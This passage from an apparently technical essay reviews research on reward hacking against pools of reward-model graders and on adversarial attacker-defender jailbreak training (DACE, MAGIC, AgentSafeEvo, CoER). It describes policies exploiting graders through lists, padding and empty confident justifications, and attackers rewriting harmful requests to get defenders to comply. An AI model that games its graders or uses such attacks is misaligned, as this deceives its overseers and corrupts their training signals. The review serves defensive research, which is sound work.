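Taking the minimum of the graders' scores stops an exploit only if at least one grader scores it low. Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that none of their five graders scored low, even though the graders came from separate pretraining runs. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data for a chat assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

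The ensemble used the mean of its members' scores. Using the minimum would probably not have helped much, because policies trained against the individual members changed in the same ways. The paper's explanation is that ensemble members disagree about answers close to the borderline between good and bad in their training data. Further from that borderline, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation moves the policy into that region.

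A pool of past graders has some advantage here, because each new round adds labelled examples of the outputs the policy now produces. But this helps only if the labels are right. If the labellers prefer unnecessary lists in every round, every reward model will learn to score them highly. Simulated experiments can't reveal this kind of error, because the gold reward model in them is correct by definition.

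How much a pool gains from extra members depends on how far their errors agree. Suppose J graders have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean's error is then

σ² · [1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J]

which equals σ²/Jₑ, where Jₑ = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) is the *effective number* of graders. In one of their tests, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. If further graders were equally correlated, 30 of them would be worth 1.75, and no number could exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

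Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers and the errors follow a normal distribution, the pool's mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. Going from one grader to four with a correlation of 0.56 lowers this limit by 18%, and an unlimited number would lower it by only 25%. The limit holds when picking answers from a fixed policy, or in a limited search whose errors remain well behaved, but not when the policy and graders keep changing in response to each other.

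A developer can't detect shared errors by looking for disagreement among graders. If every grader scores an answer 0.9, the answer may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.2 and every grader is overrating it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The developer needs outside information, such as an exact checker or human labels.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how shared errors affect a language model's training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems with no answer key. The reward was the log probability that a grader would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own grader, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become stock phrases that repeated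 the final answer and called it the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four graders: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but training again collapsed late, with the policy writing empty justifications that most of the graders accepted.

This result is more telling because averaging logarithms, as in the GAN example, already brings a pool fairly close to a worst-score pool, and because the four members came from different developers. A shared tendency to agree with confident claims was apparently enough to defeat the pool.

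None of these four was a past grader trained to reject the exploit. A reward model from an earlier round might have caught the empty justifications if someone had labelled similar ones as wrong. But it would have caught them because of those labels, so simply adding more old models to the pool would not have had the same effect.

Rentschler and Roberts got better results from outside information than from extra graders. They went back to a single grader and showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when they revealed 10% of the answers and declined only slightly when they revealed 1%. A developer choosing between three more graders and a few hundred reliable labels should probably try the labels first, at least where questions have definite answers.

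### Keeping written criteria instead of old models

When the grader is a language model following instructions, a developer can store what the grader has learned as text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ARBOR, a method for training search agents. ARBOR keeps a reusable store of grading criteria that changes along with the policy, and adds scores for the agent's intermediate steps to the basic reward.

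*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) penalizes exploits directly. At intervals during training, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run longer and ended with better results.

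The benefit remained after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. This suggests that an explicit rule against known exploits can still help after a grader has been retrained on them.

If old penalties stay on the list, the list works much like a worst-score pool, because one serious violation can outweigh everything else. It also takes far less compute, since one judge reads a longer set of instructions instead of k models reading each answer. But like vetoes, the penalties can wrongly count against good answers. If the list grows to 20 penalties and the judge wrongly applies each to 2% of good answers, independently, about a third of good answers will lose reward. The whole list also depends on one judge, so an answer that convinces the judge it has broken no rules escapes every penalty.

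## Storing past failures instead of past graders

Fictitious play trains each side against all of the other's past versions, but a pool of past graders does this only for the policy. The grader should also train against all past policies, and the image generator results showed that an equal mix of old outputs is enough to do this. A developer can therefore save past failures, train one current grader on all of them, and do without old graders.

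Suppose the grader in the three-exploit game could hold all three guards at once. If it trains only on the policy's latest outputs, it may still forget A while it learns to reject B. If it trains on stored examples of A, B and C, it can give every exploit 0 and an honest answer 0.8. The honest answer then scores 0.8 higher than any exploit, compared with only 0.13 higher under a pool with one guard of each kind. The single grader also scores each answer once instead of three times.

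With a store of past failures, a single grader can also keep rejecting old exploits and still learn quickly to reject new ones. A uniform pool of past graders that guards against old exploits for longer also takes longer to stop rewarding a new one, whereas a single grader stops rewarding a new exploit as soon as it learns to reject it. The developer can fill most of each training batch with fresh outputs, so the grader learns quickly, and use the rest to retrain it on old exploits.

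### When one grader can replace the pool

The grader needs enough capacity to learn every stored failure. If it can guard against only one, a pool of three such graders does better.

The stored examples must also represent the exploits as later policies will use them. Suppose the early padded answers also contained arithmetic mistakes. A grader can reject all of them by checking only the arithmetic, and it will then pass a later policy's padded answers if their arithmetic is right. An old grader trained on the same examples may have the same gap. But it may also have learned from examples that nobody kept, in which case the frozen grader is the only record of them.

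On the other hand, stored examples are easier to correct than frozen graders. If labellers decide that some long answers were good after all, the developer can relabel them, whereas a frozen grader would keep penalising length.

In the four-round experiment with reward models, a single model trained on all past comparisons beat the pools, but the researchers didn't test whether old exploits came back. Research on attacks against language models has come closer to testing this.

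### Collapse and forgetting in DACE

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get the defender to comply, and the defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. A separate safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judges the defender's answers. The two models take turns training for 15 steps each per round, over ten rounds, for 300 steps in total. Like a grader in co-training, the defender has to reject bad inputs from an opponent that keeps changing.

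The paper defines two ways for this to go wrong. The first is *attack strategy collapse*. Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of rewriting, which gives 120 cells. If p is the attacker's distribution over the cells, the attacker has collapsed when

H(p) / log 120 < τ

and a few cells hold most of the attacks. H is the entropy, which is highest when the attacks spread evenly over the grid, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

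The second is *defense adversarial forgetting*. Write aₜ(x) for the chance that attack x succeeds against the defender from step t. Then

F(t₀, t) = the average of aₜ(x) − aₜ₀(x) over the attacks that succeeded at step t₀

and the defender has forgotten when F exceeds a small tolerance.

This definition of forgetting can miss attacks that the defender learned to refuse and then forgot how to refuse. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 150 and 60% at step 300. F between steps 100 and 300 is −30 points, which counts as an improvement. To detect exploit recurrence, a developer should subtract the lowest success rate since step 100 from the rate at step 300, which gives a rise of 55 points.

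### Choosing which old attacks to replay

DACE stores up to 4,000 successful attacks. Each has two counts, s for replays in which it succeeded and f for replays in which it failed, and its estimated threat is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack enters with s = 1 and f = 0, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. At every defender step, the method samples a success rate for each stored attack from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, which describes how plausible each rate is given the counts. It then combines the 32 attacks with the highest samples with 64 fresh ones in the training batch.

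This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, favours attacks that still work but also gives little-tested ones a chance. An attack with one success and one failure has the same estimated success rate as an attack with ten of each, but the procedure draws a number above 0.8 about 10% of the time for the first and about 0.1% of the time for the second. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier replay method called SSP couldn't distinguish little-tested attacks from well-tested ones in this way because it ranked attacks mainly by a judge's score.

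After each replay, s rises by 1 if any of the defender's four responses is unsafe, and otherwise f rises by 1. An attack that works on one response in ten therefore counts as successful in about a third of its replays. At the start of each round, the method multiplies all counts by 0.9, so old evidence counts for less, the estimate drifts back towards 1/2, and the attack becomes more likely to be worth replaying. The replays keep the estimates current without separate evaluation games like AlphaStar's.

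The pool drops an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts total more than 2. Two failed replays can be enough, since s = 1 and f = 2 give an estimate of 0.4. Fictitious play, by contrast, never drops anything. Dropping attacks carries the same risk as deleting old policies from a payoff table.

DACE has a partial safeguard against this. The attacker gets a bonus for adding variety to the store, and the bonus is largest for the emptiest cell of the grid, so if deletions empty a cell, the bonus encourages the attacker to refill it. The attacker labels each attack with its cell, so it could get the bonus by mislabeling attacks. An independent classifier agreed with about 95% of the labels at the end of training, and agreement showed no sign of declining.

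Storing past failures takes fewer resources than storing models. It adds no trainable parameters, but the larger batches require the defender to write about 50% more responses in its half of each round, or 25% more over the whole round.

### Old attacks against the final defender

Yu and colleagues also trained versions of the system that each lacked one component. For each version, they took 4,000 attacks stored around an earlier step and replayed them against that version's final defender.

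| Version | Attacks from step 100 that succeed | Attacks from step 200 that succeed | Attacks from step 300 that succeed | Grid cells covered at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Without the replay pool | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 99.1% |
| Without the variety bonus | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 34.7% |

The replay test measures exploit recurrence more directly than any other test in the studies covered so far. It reruns attacks that beat an earlier version of the defender on its latest version, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses attacks that other people collected. In a table of checkpoints, the replay test corresponds to giving an early policy's outputs to a late grader.

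The table gives success rates only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the defender had earlier learned to refuse these attacks. Some may have worked all along. But the pattern across the second row suggests forgetting, because without the pool, the oldest attacks were the most successful. Attackers usually get stronger during training, so a defender that forgot nothing should find those attacks the easiest to refuse.

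The two versions also faced different attacks, because each test used attacks from its own run, and the defender with the pool had practised on some of the attacks in its test. This practice probably explains only part of the difference, because the defender replayed attacks 4,800 times over its 150 training steps, spread over attacks of every age, while the test used 4,000 attacks from around step 100 alone. A larger concern is that each version was trained only once.

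### The pool needs varied failures

The ablations include results on WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial requests. The starting point is MAGIC, an earlier method that has no pool and no variety bonus.

| Version | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8% |
| MAGIC with a replay pool | 17.8% |
| Full method without the variety bonus | 15.0% |
| Full method without the replay pool | 16.0% |
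| Full method | 6.8% |

Adding the pool to MAGIC lowered the success rate by 2 points, but removing it from the full method raised the rate by 9.2 points. A store of similar attacks apparently adds little to those the defender already sees. The defender trained with the full method answered 94% of harmless requests, compared with 90% without the pool, so the extra attacks didn't make it more likely to refuse everything.

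These success rates depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also scored this benchmark. When Yu and colleagues had two other models judge the same defenders, the full method's rate rose from 6.8% to 25.7% with both. MAGIC's rose from 19.8% to 46.7% with one judge and to 26.2% with GPT-4o, so the two methods scored almost the same on this benchmark under GPT-4o. They don't report the replay test under other judges, so the gap between 24.5% and 7.3% in that test may partly reflect how well each defender learned to get good scores from Qwen3Guard.

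DACE's advantage over MAGIC held up better against automated attack methods that neither defender had trained against. GPT-4o judged these tests too, and DACE's defender did better in every comparison, by an average of 4 to 11 points depending on the underlying model. But replaying past failures doesn't protect against kinds of failure that nobody has found, and multi-turn attacks, which the grid doesn't cover, still succeeded on 79% of requests against DACE's defender, compared with 85% against MAGIC's.

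### Training against the current attacker only

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender in turn, freezing each while the other trains. The paper proves that, at the equilibrium this training aims for, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including old attacks, provided a safe refusal always exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee safe responses to old attacks before the pair reaches equilibrium, and until then the defender trains only on the current attacker's prompts.

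Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models that it hadn't trained against. Its success rate was 44% halfway through training and 14% at the end, below the 33% of an untrained attacker. The success rate of DACE's attacker rose from 63% to 68% over the same period. In the last 15 steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of the grid and DACE's covered 88%. But the paper's definition of collapse uses entropy, and by that measure the two attackers were about equally concentrated, at 0.71 and 0.72 of the maximum. DACE's attacker still wrote most of its attacks in a few of the cells it covered.

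A weakening attacker also makes the defender look better than it is, just as failing exploiters may have done for AlphaStar's main agents.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result without any store. The defender is an agent that uses tools, and the attacker builds whole tasks for it, including the user's request and the information the tools return. Both models train on the same current tasks. The researchers then paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 held-out starting points. Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the old ones, so this test shows no forgetting.

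One possible reason for the difference is that each task starts from a scenario and intent drawn from a large fixed collection, which may stop the attacker from abandoning whole kinds of attack. Another is that the defender was still far from mastering its opponent, since the final attacker succeeded against it 50% of the time.

Testing defenders against old attackers is also milder than replaying stored attacks. The old attackers wrote new tasks, most of which may never have fooled any defender, while the replay test used only attacks that had once worked. When Yu and colleagues ran both tests on DACE, old attackers succeeded at most 1.9% of the time against later defenders, but 7.3% of the stored attacks from step 100 still worked. Although the two tests used different requests, a developer who runs only the milder one could easily miss old exploits that return.

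Training the defender against the current attacker still worked better than training it against one that never changes. On one agent safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 31% of the time after training against a frozen attacker and 23% after ordinary co-training. The rate fell to 18% when Wang and colleagues also gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's results varied, similar to AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule.

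### How quickly attacks become alike

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how attacks narrowed over a whole run. Tava aimed to reproduce a loss of diversity that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reported. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. The attacker's only reward was for success.

At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava measured how far apart the eight were, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and divided the result by the same figure for the untrained attacker. After 12 rounds, the attackers in the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%.

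In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before declining. Attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length gives 71%, 68% and 72%, with wide margins of error. One style of request grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late, but the final mixture differed a great deal between runs.

Tava didn't include a run with a frozen defender, so the narrowing may come from rewarding success rather than from co-training. The study also didn't replay old attacks against later defenders. Its results do suggest that an ordinary store would accumulate near-copies, which made up at most 5% of the attacks on each behaviour at the start and 13% to 21% at the end. A developer who samples uniformly from such a store would fill much of each batch with repeats. Sampling evenly across kinds of failure would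 avoid this, provided someone can sort the failures.

Replaying examples doesn't restore variety by itself, since DACE's attacker still covered little of the grid when it had a pool but no variety bonus.

### Keeping the attackers as well

Unlike a stored attack, which is a fixed text, a stored attacker can write new attacks and adapt them to its target. *CoER* (2026) uses stored attackers to help protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. After a phase of adversarial training, it runs the retained attackers against two stronger models, and the attackers adapt to each model's visible behaviour. It then trains the defender to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, which consist of cases where the stronger model resisted the attack and finished its task, plus some ordinary successes.

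The demonstrations show the defender what to do, which a record of failures can't. The equivalent for graders would be to keep some old policies, have them write new answers to current questions, and label those answers. This would help if the stored exploits were no longer representative, for example because the questions had changed.

The number of different opponents also seems to matter. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note that earlier defences made game-playing agents robust to one particular adversary but left them vulnerable to new ones. They trained agents against varied populations of opponents, and agents trained against larger populations were more robust, as measured by how long a new adversary had to train to beat them. The experiments used only two simple environments. A developer who trains a new policy against a grader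 could similarly record how soon exploits appear.

### Attackers are not graders

In the attack studies, the developer usually stores the attacker's side and trains a defender on it, whereas a grader pool stores the defending side and trains the policy on it.

| Attack studies | Co-training a policy and a grader |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Policy |
| Defender | Grader |
| Stored attacks | Stored exploits |
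| Safety judge | Exact checker or human labels |
| The developer deploys the defender | The developer deploys the policy |

The finding that GAN discriminators forget old fakes should carry over to graders, because a reward model or verifier is also a neural network that trains on its opponent's latest outputs. DACE's result suggests that filling a third of each batch with old failures can prevent much of this forgetting.

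Replay should be simpler for a grader than for a defender. A defender has to write new responses to each old attack, and a judge has to assess them. An exploit that people have labelled as bad stays bad whichever grader scores it, so people only need to label it once. The same examples make it easy to test whether old failures recur. After each update, the developer can score all stored exploits with the new grader and look for any that an earlier grader rejected and the new one accepts. The developer should leave some examples of each exploit out of training for this test, because otherwise the grader could pass by memorising them.

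The results on variety carry over less well. DACE rewards its attacker for finding many kinds of attack, but no developer would reward a policy it hoped to deploy for finding many kinds of exploit. A store filled by ordinary training will contain whatever exploits the policy happened to find. Disposable exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league could fill it with more varied failures, but the developer would have to train them and label their answers.

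The attack studies also can't show whether a policy would become honest, because an attacker earns nothing for an honest request and so keeps attacking however good the defender becomes. DACE's attacker became more successful against outside models even while its own defender held it to a success rate of about 5%. That is fine for a developer who wants the defender, but if the attacker were the policy, the model due for deployment would have learned exploits that work on other models and rarely on its own grader.

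In co-training, honest answers do earn reward, so blocking the exploits could be enough to make honesty the better choice. But DACE, MAGIC, AgentSafeEvo and Tava's experiment trained the attacker only against the current defender. None tested whether a collection of past defenders would have changed the attacker's behaviour, which is the relevant question for a grader pool.
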